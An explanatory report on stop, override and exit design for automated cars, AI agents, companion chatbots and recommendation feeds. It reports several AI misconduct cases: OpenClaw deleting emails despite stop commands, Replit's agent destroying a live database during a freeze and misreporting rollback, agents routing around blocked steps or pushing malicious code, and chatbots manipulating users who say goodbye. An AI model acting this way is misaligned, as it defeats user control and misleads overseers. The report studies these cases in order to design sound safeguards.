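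The delay had a sensible purpose, and if the system warned about every uncertain object, drivers would get used to the warnings and start to ignore them. Designers can instead give an early, quiet notice and reserve the strong alarm for when the driver has to act. One of the autumn proposals supports this by specifying that advance notice to a fallback user does not start the formal handover.

Accidental override happens when someone switches the system off without meaning to. NHTSA classified 111 of its 467 Autopilot crashes as cases where the car left the road after the driver's input had inadvertently disengaged the automated steering. In the data, the driver appears to take control but then does not steer. Requiring more force on the wheel to disengage the system would prevent some of these crashes, but it would also make deliberate override harder for drivers with weak arms. A clear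 sound and vibration at every disengagement would help without requiring more force.

The last failure is a stop that creates a new hazard. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the robotaxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 meters). Pulling over is normally a good way to make a vehicle safe, but the robotaxi had not detected the person underneath it. Stopping in the lane can also be dangerous, because a car approaching at 130 kilometers per hour may hit the stationary vehicle, and the passengers may be unable to get out safely.

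This failure is the easiest to overlook because the system may record it as a success. In April 2026, SAE International, the engineering organization that defines the levels of driving automation, noted that the draft UN text required no report when a vehicle achieved a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe location (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The text also did not define an unsafe location. A manufacturer could therefore count every completed stop as a success and never learn how many had put somebody in danger. The manufacturer should record where each vehicle stopped, how long it stayed there and how other traffic had to respond.

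### Monitoring the driver or stopping the car

Designers can make sure the driver is ready to take over, or make the car safe without the driver. Driver monitoring is cheaper and works in cars that cannot reach the hard shoulder on their own. It can also improve behavior. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2024) followed 14 people who drove with Autopilot for a month and found that the number of attention warnings that escalated fell by 64 percent after the first week. But drivers also learned how to time their responses, and some returned to other activities as soon as the warning stopped. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is.

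Even a driver who passes every check can fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable driving system on a test track for about half an hour, until it failed to react to a stationary car or a large garbage bag in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28 percent) still hit the object while looking at it. Some had expected their car to respond. A few may have thought the bag harmless, but this does not explain the collisions with the stationary car.

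Any monitoring system can contribute only so much to a controllability rating, because a camera can measure where a driver is looking but not whether the driver expects to have to act. If 28 percent of drivers who appeared attentive failed to avoid harm in a real hazardous event, the event would be rated C3 no matter how good the camera was.

An automatic safe stop avoids this problem because it needs no human response, but it works only when the system detects that something is wrong. The lane-keeping software in the street example did not detect that it was steering toward a pedestrian, so it would not have begun a minimum risk maneuver. A separate system that checks the car's path could catch some of these faults. For the rest, the only protection inside the car is a watching driver, who cannot always prevent harm.

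The two measures therefore cover different failures, and the better choice depends on what the designer expects the driver to do. If a car lets the driver watch films, it has to be able to stop safely without the driver's help, and it should monitor the driver mainly to decide when to begin stopping. Regulation 157 takes this approach. It does not require the driver to watch the road, but the system must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and showing signs of being awake, and issue a transition demand if these checks fail.

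A car that still needs its driver to catch its mistakes must monitor the driver, but a manufacturer should not treat monitoring as proof that the driver will catch them. The manufacturer would do better to restrict the system to roads where mistakes develop slowly, and to have the car slow down as soon as the driver stops responding. If the monitoring wrongly flags an attentive driver, slowing from 130 to 100 kilometers per hour delays the driver only slightly, and it cuts the energy of a crash by about 40 percent.

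## Designing stop and undo for AI agents

A driver can override a car's software because the brake pedal acts on the brakes. Users of AI agents often have only a text box, and what they type goes to the same model that is causing the problem.

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as an email account or a command line. The user sets a goal, and a program called the harness sends the model the goal and a record of everything so far. The model replies with a request, for example to delete an email. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model, which then requests the next action. The harness is ordinary software and can end the loop at any point, but the model only produces text, so a "stop" message that reaches only the model may not end the loop.

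### Why a typed "stop" can fail

In many agents, a typed "stop" is added to the session record like any other message. The harness may hold it until the current step ends, which can take minutes if the step is a long command. The model then reads it alongside the goal, the earlier instructions and perhaps thousands of lines of results, and usually stops, though nothing forces it to.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, define an AI system as controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it while it runs, and if it stays useful without them. In their tests, agents often treated control signals as conversational preferences and carried on.

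An instruction can also be lost during compaction, when a harness replaces older parts of the record with a summary. Many harnesses do this when the record grows too long, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If the summary leaves out "ask before deleting," that instruction is no longer in the model's input.

Even if the model obeys a stop command, work it has already started may continue. Agents write scripts and run them in the background, hand tasks to other agents, and send requests to outside services in bulk. A script that deletes old mail runs without further input from the model, so it can keep deleting emails while the chat window shows the agent as idle.

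### The OpenClaw case

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, could not stop OpenClaw while it was sorting her email. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval before acting. This worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which condenses the agent's earlier context to free up space, and by her account the agent lost the instruction to wait.

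Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and ended every process there. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent moved hundreds of emails to the trash or the archive, where people can often still find them, so the permanent loss may have been smaller than the headlines suggest. These accounts rest on Yue's own posts, and the cause they give is her diagnosis. She had also tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one.

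Yue called it a "rookie mistake," Ahmed reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026). That seems too hard on her. She had first tried the agent on something unimportant, and the safeguard failed only at a size the trial never reached.

When she confronted the agent afterward, it replied that it had saved a hard rule to show a plan and get approval before acting. A saved rule may survive compaction, but it is still text that the model can fail to follow.

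About a day later, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that recognizes more phrases as stop commands, including "please stop" and "stop openclaw," with equivalents in at least nine other languages. The release notes don't mention Yue, so the timing may be a coincidence. A phrase counts only if it is the whole message, so "stop when you get to March" doesn't end the task. But "please stop deleting my emails," which a frightened user is quite likely to type, would presumably reach the model as ordinary text. A stop button avoids both accidental stops and missed commands because it doesn't depend on wording.

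### Seven design steps

A designer can build stop and undo into an agent in this order:

1. Sort the agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them.
2. Require approval only for the actions that nobody can undo.
3. Put the stop outside the model.
4. Make the stop reachable from any device the user has.
5. Revoke the agent's credentials when the user stops it.
6. Show the user what the agent did.
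7. Keep an undo period long enough for the user to notice a problem.

The early steps make the later ones less critical. If an agent can't do anything irreversible without approval, a user whose stop command takes effect slowly has some tidying up to do but doesn't lose a database.

### Sorting actions and asking for approval

The table sorts some actions of an office agent.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Suitable control |
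|---|---|---|
| Edit a document that keeps old versions | Yes | None beforehand |
| Move emails to a recoverable bin | Yes, until the bin empties | A limit on the number at one time |
| Send an email | No, once it has gone | A delay before sending, or approval |
| Empty the bin | No | Approval |
| Publish the customer list | No | A ban |

Designers can often make an action reversible instead of asking the user to approve it. For example, a mail program can hold each outgoing message for five minutes so that the user can take it back.

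The same action can be reversible in one situation and irreversible in another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that reviews the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Some commands discard any changes a programmer has not yet saved to the project's history, so the check determines whether there are any such changes before the command runs. A fixed list of dangerous commands would either always block the command or never block it.

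The number of things an agent changes at once also matters. Restarting one process is routine, but in an incident inside Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. A check flagged the commands before they ran. A cap on that number would also have caught them, whatever the agent's reason for issuing them.

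The harness has to enforce approval. Yue's rule failed because it only instructed the model to get approval first, and the harness would carry out a deletion without it. If the harness blocks any deletion that lacks a recorded approval, the safeguard doesn't depend on the model retaining the instruction.

The prompt also has to show the action that will run. The OpenClaw release fixed a flaw that could hide part of a command behind misleading approval text. Because of that flaw, a careful user might have approved something they had never seen.

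### Building the stop

A stop outside the model acts on the harness or the computer it runs on. It should end the loop, cancel queued requests, and end every script and other agent that the agent started. The harness has to keep a list of these, because a user won't have time to find background processes while an agent is deleting their email. The stop should also stay engaged until a person resets it, like the emergency stop button on a factory machine, so that a scheduled job or an automatic restart doesn't set the agent going again.

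Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can itself do damage. An agent stopped while moving a database may leave half of it in each place. Designers can let the agent finish a step that is dangerous to split, provided the step is short. They can also offer a pause, during which the agent starts no new actions but keeps the record, so that the user can check what has happened and then resume, correct or end the task. The large button should probably pause everything at once and then offer the other choices, so that the user doesn't have to decide under pressure whether the agent is really going wrong.

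The user may be away from the agent's computer when the agent needs to be stopped. An agent that takes instructions from a phone should therefore have a stop control on the phone, and the stop command should not wait in the same queue as chat messages. If the connection between the phone and the agent's computer fails, the agent may still be connected to the email account. One solution is to give the agent a permission that expires every minute unless a control service renews it, so that a lost connection halts the agent. The drawback is that a poor connection also interrupts work the user wants done.

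Revoking an agent's credentials can stop actions that the other measures miss. An agent gets into an email account with a password or an access token, a string of characters that the email provider accepts in place of a password. If the user cancels the token at the provider, a forgotten script can no longer delete anything in the account, even if it keeps running. Some tokens keep working until they expire, even after the user cancels them, so designers should choose short-lived ones. They should also give the agent its own credentials, because a user will hesitate to cancel a token that the calendar, phone and accounting software also use.

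### Showing what happened and undoing it

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), this happened during a "code and action freeze," which was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems. Evidently, Lemkin had declared the freeze but nothing in the software enforced it.

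Lemkin then asked about getting the data back, and the agent said a rollback would not work. That was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. But the passage it quoted refers to the "development environment," and the lost data was in the live one, so Lemkin had some reason to doubt that a rollback would work.

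He nearly didn't use the undo because he relied on the agent to tell him about it. A language model's account of what it did and what is possible can be plausible but wrong. The list of actions should therefore come from the harness or the affected service, with an undo button beside each entry. The list also has to separate the agent's deletions from the user's own, or restoring everything will bring back items the user meant to delete.

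Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. Separating the databases probably helps most, because it works even if the user doesn't notice a problem.

The undo period has to last until people notice the loss, which may take months for an old invoice. The agent must also be unable to shorten the period. Bins and backups give no protection if the agent's credentials let it empty the bin or delete the backup.

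Some effects remain even after an action is undone. Restoring a deleted database doesn't bring back the orders that customers couldn't place while it was gone, and sending an apology doesn't make people forget the original email.

### Illustrative example: an agent deletes email

Suppose an agent starts deleting the wrong emails at 2 per second. The user notices after 15 seconds and needs another 30 to reach the computer and stop it. The loss is

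2 × (15 + 30) = 90 emails.

If the harness had already sent the email provider 50 more deletions that the stop doesn't cancel, the loss is 140. The table leaves such queued work out. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Design | Emails deleted | Permanently lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop only at the computer | 2 × (15 + 30) = 90 | 90 |
| Stop on the phone, taking 5 seconds | 2 × (15 + 5) = 40 | 40 |
| Batch limit: approval needed after every 20 | 20 | 20 |
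| Recoverable bin, kept for 30 days | 90 | 0, if the user restores them in time |
| Batch limit and bin | 20 | 0, if the user restores them in time |

The phone stop cuts the loss by more than half, but it can't save the 30 emails the agent deletes before the user notices. The batch limit does better because the agent reaches it after 10 seconds, before the user notices. It also works if the user is asleep. In eight hours, an agent with no limit could delete 57,600 emails, or the whole inbox if it holds fewer.

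The limit works only if the user reads the prompt. A user who clicks "approve" four times without looking loses 100 emails, more than they would have lost with no limit.

The bin extends the time budget by giving the user 30 days to recover each deleted email, which would otherwise be lost for good. This helps more than any improvement to the stop button, and for email it requires little except storage.

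### Approval before each action, or watching and interrupting

Requiring approval for each action lets the user block a harmful one before it happens, whereas interruption comes after the agent has begun and can't prevent an irreversible first action. Approval is safer in theory, but people who approve hundreds of actions a day stop reading the requests, as they do with other confirmations.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those commands were presumably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that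 appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers, who were asked about every command, caught only 6 that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Real users might do better, but they would have to do several times better to match the check, and many choose not to review every action. Sixty-two percent have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

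When Claude Code asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39 percent of the time. A rejected plan may be clumsy rather than dangerous, but the figure suggests that people pay attention to a few large decisions and not to many small ones.

With experience, users also seem to shift on their own from approving each action to interrupting the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with the company's agents. New users gave Claude Code full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted around 9 percent of work steps, compared with about 5 percent for new users, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step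 in when something goes wrong.

Other explanations are also plausible. Manual approval was the default at the time, and Anthropic notes that part of the change may reflect people adjusting the settings to their preferences. People who stay with a product long enough to count as experienced may also have trusted it more from the start. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether people interrupted in time, since it counts a user who stops an agent after it has deleted the wrong folder the same as one who stops it before.

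Watching gets harder as agents work for longer. Anthropic found that among the longest-running Claude Code sessions, the time before the agent stopped rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. Few people watch a screen that long. A user who checks every ten minutes will first see a problem five minutes after it starts, on average, and in the email example 600 emails would be gone by then. People were also less involved in complex tasks. The Decoder reports human involvement in 87 percent of tool calls for simple tasks on Anthropic's public interface, but 67 percent for complex ones.

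Agents can make up for some of this by pausing to ask questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as people interrupted it. But an agent asks only when its model detects some uncertainty, and the model behind Yue's agent evidently detected none.

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced manual approval with the automated check as the default for Claude Code on most of its paid plans. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but the result agrees with the experiment.

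The check makes harm less likely but doesn't help the user intervene. It may make intervening harder, because someone who never sees a prompt knows less about what the agent is doing. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the check with synthetic cases, and it still missed 7 percent of them after improvements. These cases were harder than ordinary traffic, so the usual miss rate should be lower.

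The evidence favors letting agents take reversible actions that people can interrupt, with limits on how fast damage can build up, and requiring approval for the few actions that nobody can undo. Similarly, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Training models to accept a stop

A stop outside the model works better if the model doesn't act against it. Even without any wish to survive, an agent with command-line access could in principle restart a process the user has ended, or find another way to finish the task. In another of Anthropic's internal incidents, an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the automated check blocked the attempt.

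Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that its overriding objective is to keep humans in meaningful control of AI, and that models must not try to evade human oversight. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The rule about failing is harder to follow in daily use, because developers train agents to complete tasks, and a route blocked by a rule looks much like any other obstacle.

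Microsoft is not yet training models on the code. It planned to revise the draft after a public consultation and use the new version for models from 2027 on, so a buyer in December 2026 can't rely on that training. Even a well-trained model still needs the external stop, because training changes what a model usually does, and people need the stop most when the model is doing something unusual.

### Facing someone else's agent

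A person who receives an agent's emails, or reviews the code it submits, has no stop button and often doesn't know who does.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he closed a code contribution from an account that appeared to be an OpenClaw agent, and the account then published a blog post attacking him. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, Shambaugh responded by asking the account's unknown owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. The account posted an apology but kept contributing to other projects. Shambaugh had no way to find out whether the owner had directed all of this, which Willison notes is possible because it is easy to prompt an agent to behave this way.

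A better-documented case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarizes the detailed account that AISI published on 23 October. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards, and it acknowledged that these choices partly enabled the behavior. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

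The maintainer's refusal kept the code out of the project because nothing enters it unless a maintainer accepts it. The maintainer's warning had less effect; the agent replied that it was unfair, according to Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026). The agent also tried again after a first refusal, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Anthropic révèle que Mythos 5 a tenté de soumettre du code malveillant* (2026).

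Only AISI's staff could stop the agent, and for up to three days they didn't know about a problem that the maintainer had already seen. The unsanctioned activity in the test ran from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical paper that Willison quotes, and AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since said it will add real-time monitoring and finer network controls to future tests. These changes should shorten the delay, but the maintainer would still have no way to reach anyone who could stop the agent.

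Outsiders can protect what they control. For example, a software maintainer can refuse code, limit contributions from new accounts, and report an account to the hosting site, which can suspend it. Blocking accounts one at a time does little to stop an agent that can open more. These measures would not have kept the blog post about Shambaugh offline, because it appeared on a site he didn't run.

Letting any stranger stop an agent would be risky, as it would be with a vehicle. Agents read web pages and emails that anyone can write, and attackers already plant instructions there to hijack them. If agents obeyed a stranger's instruction to stop, a competitor could halt a company's agents by putting "stop" on its own website.

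A narrower right, which avoids most of the trouble, would let anyone tell an agent to stop contacting them or to leave their project alone. The harness would enforce the request for all of the operator's agents and accounts. If a request were false or malicious, the operator would lose only one contact, and the agent's other work could continue. Operators should also label their agents' accounts as automated and give an address that a person reads. If the AISI agent's account had carried such an address, the maintainer could have warned somebody able to shut the agent down.

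## Designing ways to leave or switch off a service

People affected by someone else's AI agent depend on its operator to stop it. Users of companion chatbots, recommendation feeds and driverless taxis should have more control, because they chose the service and can leave it. But the company that runs the service designs how users can leave, and it usually earns more when they stay.

A designer or evaluator can check any exit in this order:

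1. Can the person find it?
2. Does it work?
3. Does it last?
4. What does leaving cost?
5. Can a child or a person in distress use it?

If an exit fails an early check, the later ones are pointless. For example, it doesn't matter how long a setting lasts if nobody can find it. The fifth check repeats the other four with the people most likely to have trouble. The same checks apply to a setting that turns off personalized recommendations, although this is strictly an opt-out because the user keeps the service.

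The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps explain the fourth check. Unhappy customers can leave (exit) or complain (voice), and either can push a company to improve. But leaving requires somewhere better to go. Someone who quits Instagram can't bring the friends who post there, and a chatbot user can't move a year of shared conversations to a rival app. A passenger who gets out of a robotaxi in the middle lane steps into traffic. In such cases, a working exit is of little use until the designer also reduces what people lose or risk by leaving.

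### Saying goodbye to a companion chatbot

Users can close a chatbot app with one swipe, but some say goodbye first, which gives the chatbot a chance to reply. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 12 to 23 percent of chatbot conversations across three datasets. The share exceeded half in the longest conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to get a reply as they leave.

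The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and sent a goodbye from a prepared list. No human users took part, although the researchers call these farewells "real" in the paper's abstract. Two of the researchers classified the replies. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty for leaving, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

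| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37 percent covers the first five apps (374 of 1,000 replies). Including Flourish, a wellness app, lowers it to 31 percent. Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can simply let people leave, but one app isn't enough to tell whether its mission, business model or instructions to the model made the difference. The test also can't show that the other companies wanted these replies. A model playing a clingy character may produce them without being told to, and the user has to deal with them either way.

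De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies delay people from leaving by having 1,161 adults chat with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After the companion replied, participants could leave by pressing a prominent button and confirming. Those who received a plain goodbye stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages for those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The four other manipulative replies also kept people longer than the plain goodbye.

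Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while anger led people to write back to the more forceful ones. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In 75 percent, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43 percent they answered politely, as they might answer a human.

An extra minute and a half is a small harm, and these participants had only just started using the chatbot. A follow-up experiment found the same effect after 5 minutes of chat as after 15, but neither is like a year of nightly conversations for a lonely person. The effect on that person could be much larger, or it could fade as the trick becomes familiar.

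Customers are unlikely to make companies drop the most effective tactic, whether by leaving or by complaining (Hirschman's "exit" and "voice"). In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated the company behind it. Pleading with the user or pretending to grab their arm made people more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply, which had held people longest, did neither.

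Laws on companion chatbots have so far mostly addressed dangers other than difficulty leaving. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds a break reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. Someone who chats for 40 minutes every night would never see the three-hour reminders, and neither law covers how a chatbot responds when a user says goodbye. Washington State's HB 2225, which takes effect in January 2027, does, but only for minors. Among other techniques, it prohibits simulating loneliness or guilt when a minor wants to end a conversation or delete an account.

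Designers can make a chatbot treat a goodbye as an instruction to end the conversation, without waiting for a law to require it. The chatbot would send one short reply with no questions or promises. If the user has talked about suicide before saying goodbye, the chatbot should instead respond to the danger and offer a way to reach a crisis line, even though this prolongs the conversation.

### Turning down unwanted recommendations

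YouTube has several buttons for people who want to keep using the service but stop seeing some of what it recommends. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for an open internet, tested these buttons with volunteers who installed a browser extension.

The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* randomly assigned volunteers to groups, and the button sent YouTube a different signal for each group and nothing for a control group. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the ones people had rejected. It collected data from 22,722 people between December 2021 and June 2022. Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs of videos for similarity, and a machine learning model judged the rest.

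According to Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, YouTube's most effective feedback option, "Don't recommend channel," prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations. "Not interested," whose name comes closest to what most users mean, prevented 11 percent.

### Illustrative example: what a button leaves in the feed

A percentage reduction is easier to judge as a number of videos:

unwanted videos left = unwanted videos before × (1 − reduction)

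Tubefilter (2022) reports that, among the pairs the research assistants judged, 39 percent of recommendations were unwanted when YouTube received no feedback. Using "Don't recommend channel" cuts that share by 43 percent, leaving about 22 unwanted recommendations out of every 100 (39 × (1 − 0.43)).

The 39 percent is not the share of a normal feed that people didn't want, because Mozilla mostly picked pairs to cover a wide range of predicted similarity. The last column of the table therefore assumes a feed in which 10 of every 100 videos are unwanted. (The 10 is invented.)

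| Signal sent to YouTube | Reduction | Left, starting from 39 in 100 | Left, starting from 10 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39 | 10 |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 22 | 5.7 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 28 | 7.1 |
| Dislike | 12% | 34 | 8.8 |
| Not interested | 11% | 35 | 8.9 |

A person who scrolls past 300 recommendations a day in the second feed would see 30 unwanted ones without giving feedback and 17 even with the best feedback button. That may be tolerable if the videos are about cooking, but not if they are about starving oneself and the viewer is recovering from an eating disorder.

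YouTube objected to the study, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo that its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints because this could create echo chambers. Mozilla acknowledged that one click perhaps shouldn't suppress a topic forever. These are fair points, but users who press "Not interested" can't tell how little the button does. A company that wants its button to have a narrow effect should say so on the label and give users another control for blocking a subject completely.

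### Whether the effect lasts

More recent results from TikTok look much better. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts in the mobile app and copied their viewing histories, so that several accounts could start from the same point and then behave differently. In the first test, the accounts had watched many cooking videos. Cooking then made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching the videos, 16 percent for those that skipped them, and 4.75 percent for those that marked them "Not Interested." The last figure was not measurably different from the figure for an account with no such history.

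The button therefore cut cooking videos by 84 percent compared with watching them, and by 70 percent compared with skipping them, which an annoyed user would do anyway. The TikTok accounts rejected every cooking video they saw, whereas Mozilla measured what happened after people rejected particular videos in ordinary use, so these figures don't show that TikTok's button is six or eight times as good as YouTube's.

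TikTok's button does badly on the first check because users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video to find it, and few people would look under "Share" for a way to see less of something.

To test whether the effect lasted, the researchers had some accounts start watching the rejected topic again, in 15 runs across cooking, fitness and sports betting. They counted the topic as having returned if an account received significantly more videos on it than a matching account that was still rejecting them. The topic returned in 5 of the 15 runs for accounts that had used the button, and in 11 for accounts that had only skipped videos.

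A feed should partly do this, because people change their minds. But a gambler who watches a few betting videos late at night hasn't necessarily changed their mind about quitting, and a feed that learns from viewing can't easily distinguish a relapse from a renewed interest. A block that stays in place until the user deliberately lifts it would handle both cases, since someone who wants cooking videos again can lift it in the settings. TikTok's keyword filters may come closer to this, but the audit didn't test them.

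Automated accounts also behave more consistently than people do, and findings about feeds go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments after three years and got substantially different results. Evaluators should rerun such tests on the current version of the app rather than rely on published figures, including the ones above.

### Tools for teenagers

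Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (September 2025) reports tests of 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers by a group that included the former Meta employee Arturo Béjar. The testers tried each tool in realistic situations, using accounts for fictional teenagers, parents and malicious strangers. They rated 30 tools red, meaning the tools no longer existed or a user could get around them in under three minutes. Nine were yellow, meaning they worked but had serious limitations, and eight were green.

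Most of these tools are filters or contact limits, so the total is not a score for Instagram's exits. The findings on switching things off are more useful here:

- After testers marked videos of graphic injuries "Not Interested," Instagram showed them more, including videos of people breaking bones.
- To cut down on notifications, a teenager had to review 50 switches on 10 screens.
- Teenagers could not set themselves a time limit, only a reminder that they could dismiss for the day.

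The testers concluded that a teenager who wanted a less harmful feed might have to reset all recommendations, which also removes the ones they like. That is a lot to lose to get rid of one subject, and the testers expected similar content to return anyway.

The testing had no control group, so it couldn't measure how much "Not Interested" reduced such videos, only establish that many still got through. Some of the organizations behind it also campaign for stricter laws. Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts, according to Value the Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. But the testers recorded their screens, and anyone can easily check a count of 50 switches.

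Being able to complain doesn't make up for a service that is hard to leave or switch off. Fairplay cites estimates from Meta that fewer than 1 percent of users who have a harmful experience report it, and that 2 percent of those who report one get help. At those rates, reporting leads to help for at most about 2 in every 10,000 users harmed.

A 2026 follow-up tested child safety features on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. According to the Social Science Research Council, testers asked whether each feature works as described and whether a child can realistically use it. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports that 51 of 86 features failed. Of these, nine were missing, 34 were broken, and eight worked but were buried so deep in the settings that an average child would not find them or manage to set them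 up. Twelve of the broken features were also buried this deep. Only a third of the tools against compulsive use passed. TikTok replied that its own review had found its features working as intended.

The study's leader, Laura Edelson, concluded that making the safest settings the default works very well. Children then don't have to find the settings themselves, and they are protected even if they don't realize anything is wrong. Services still need exits, because no default suits every child and adults need exits too.

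### Article 38 and the Dutch case against Meta

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means automatically using personal data to assess someone's interests or behavior. Under Article 27, users must be able to choose between versions directly and easily in the part of the interface where the recommendations appear. Neither article specifies how long a choice must last.

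Meta offered Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, Meta had hidden it behind a logo, and people who chose it lost direct access to unrelated features such as private messages. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the app also switched back to the profiled feed after the user closed it.

Bits of Freedom sued, and on 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled against Meta. It gave the company two weeks to make a user's choice permanent, even when the user moved to another section or reopened the app. The penalty for not complying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) relates the ruling to choice fatigue, in which people eventually give up after having to make the same choice repeatedly.

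Meta appealed, but it changed the interface for Dutch users in January 2026. By February most of them could choose between the two feeds, according to Bits of Freedom (2026). On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order. MLex's *Meta faces higher penalty cap in Dutch ruling over non-profiled feeds* (2026) reports that the court also raised the cap on possible penalties to €10 million.

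Both rulings came from summary proceedings, a fast procedure for provisional orders. They apply only in the Netherlands, so a user in Belgium can't rely on them, although the same EU law applies there. The order also doesn't make the chronological feed safe, since that feed still shows whatever the accounts a user follows post. But evaluators can draw a simple test from the case that needs no access to the algorithm. They can choose the other feed, close the app, open it again and see which feed appears.

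### Getting out of a driverless taxi

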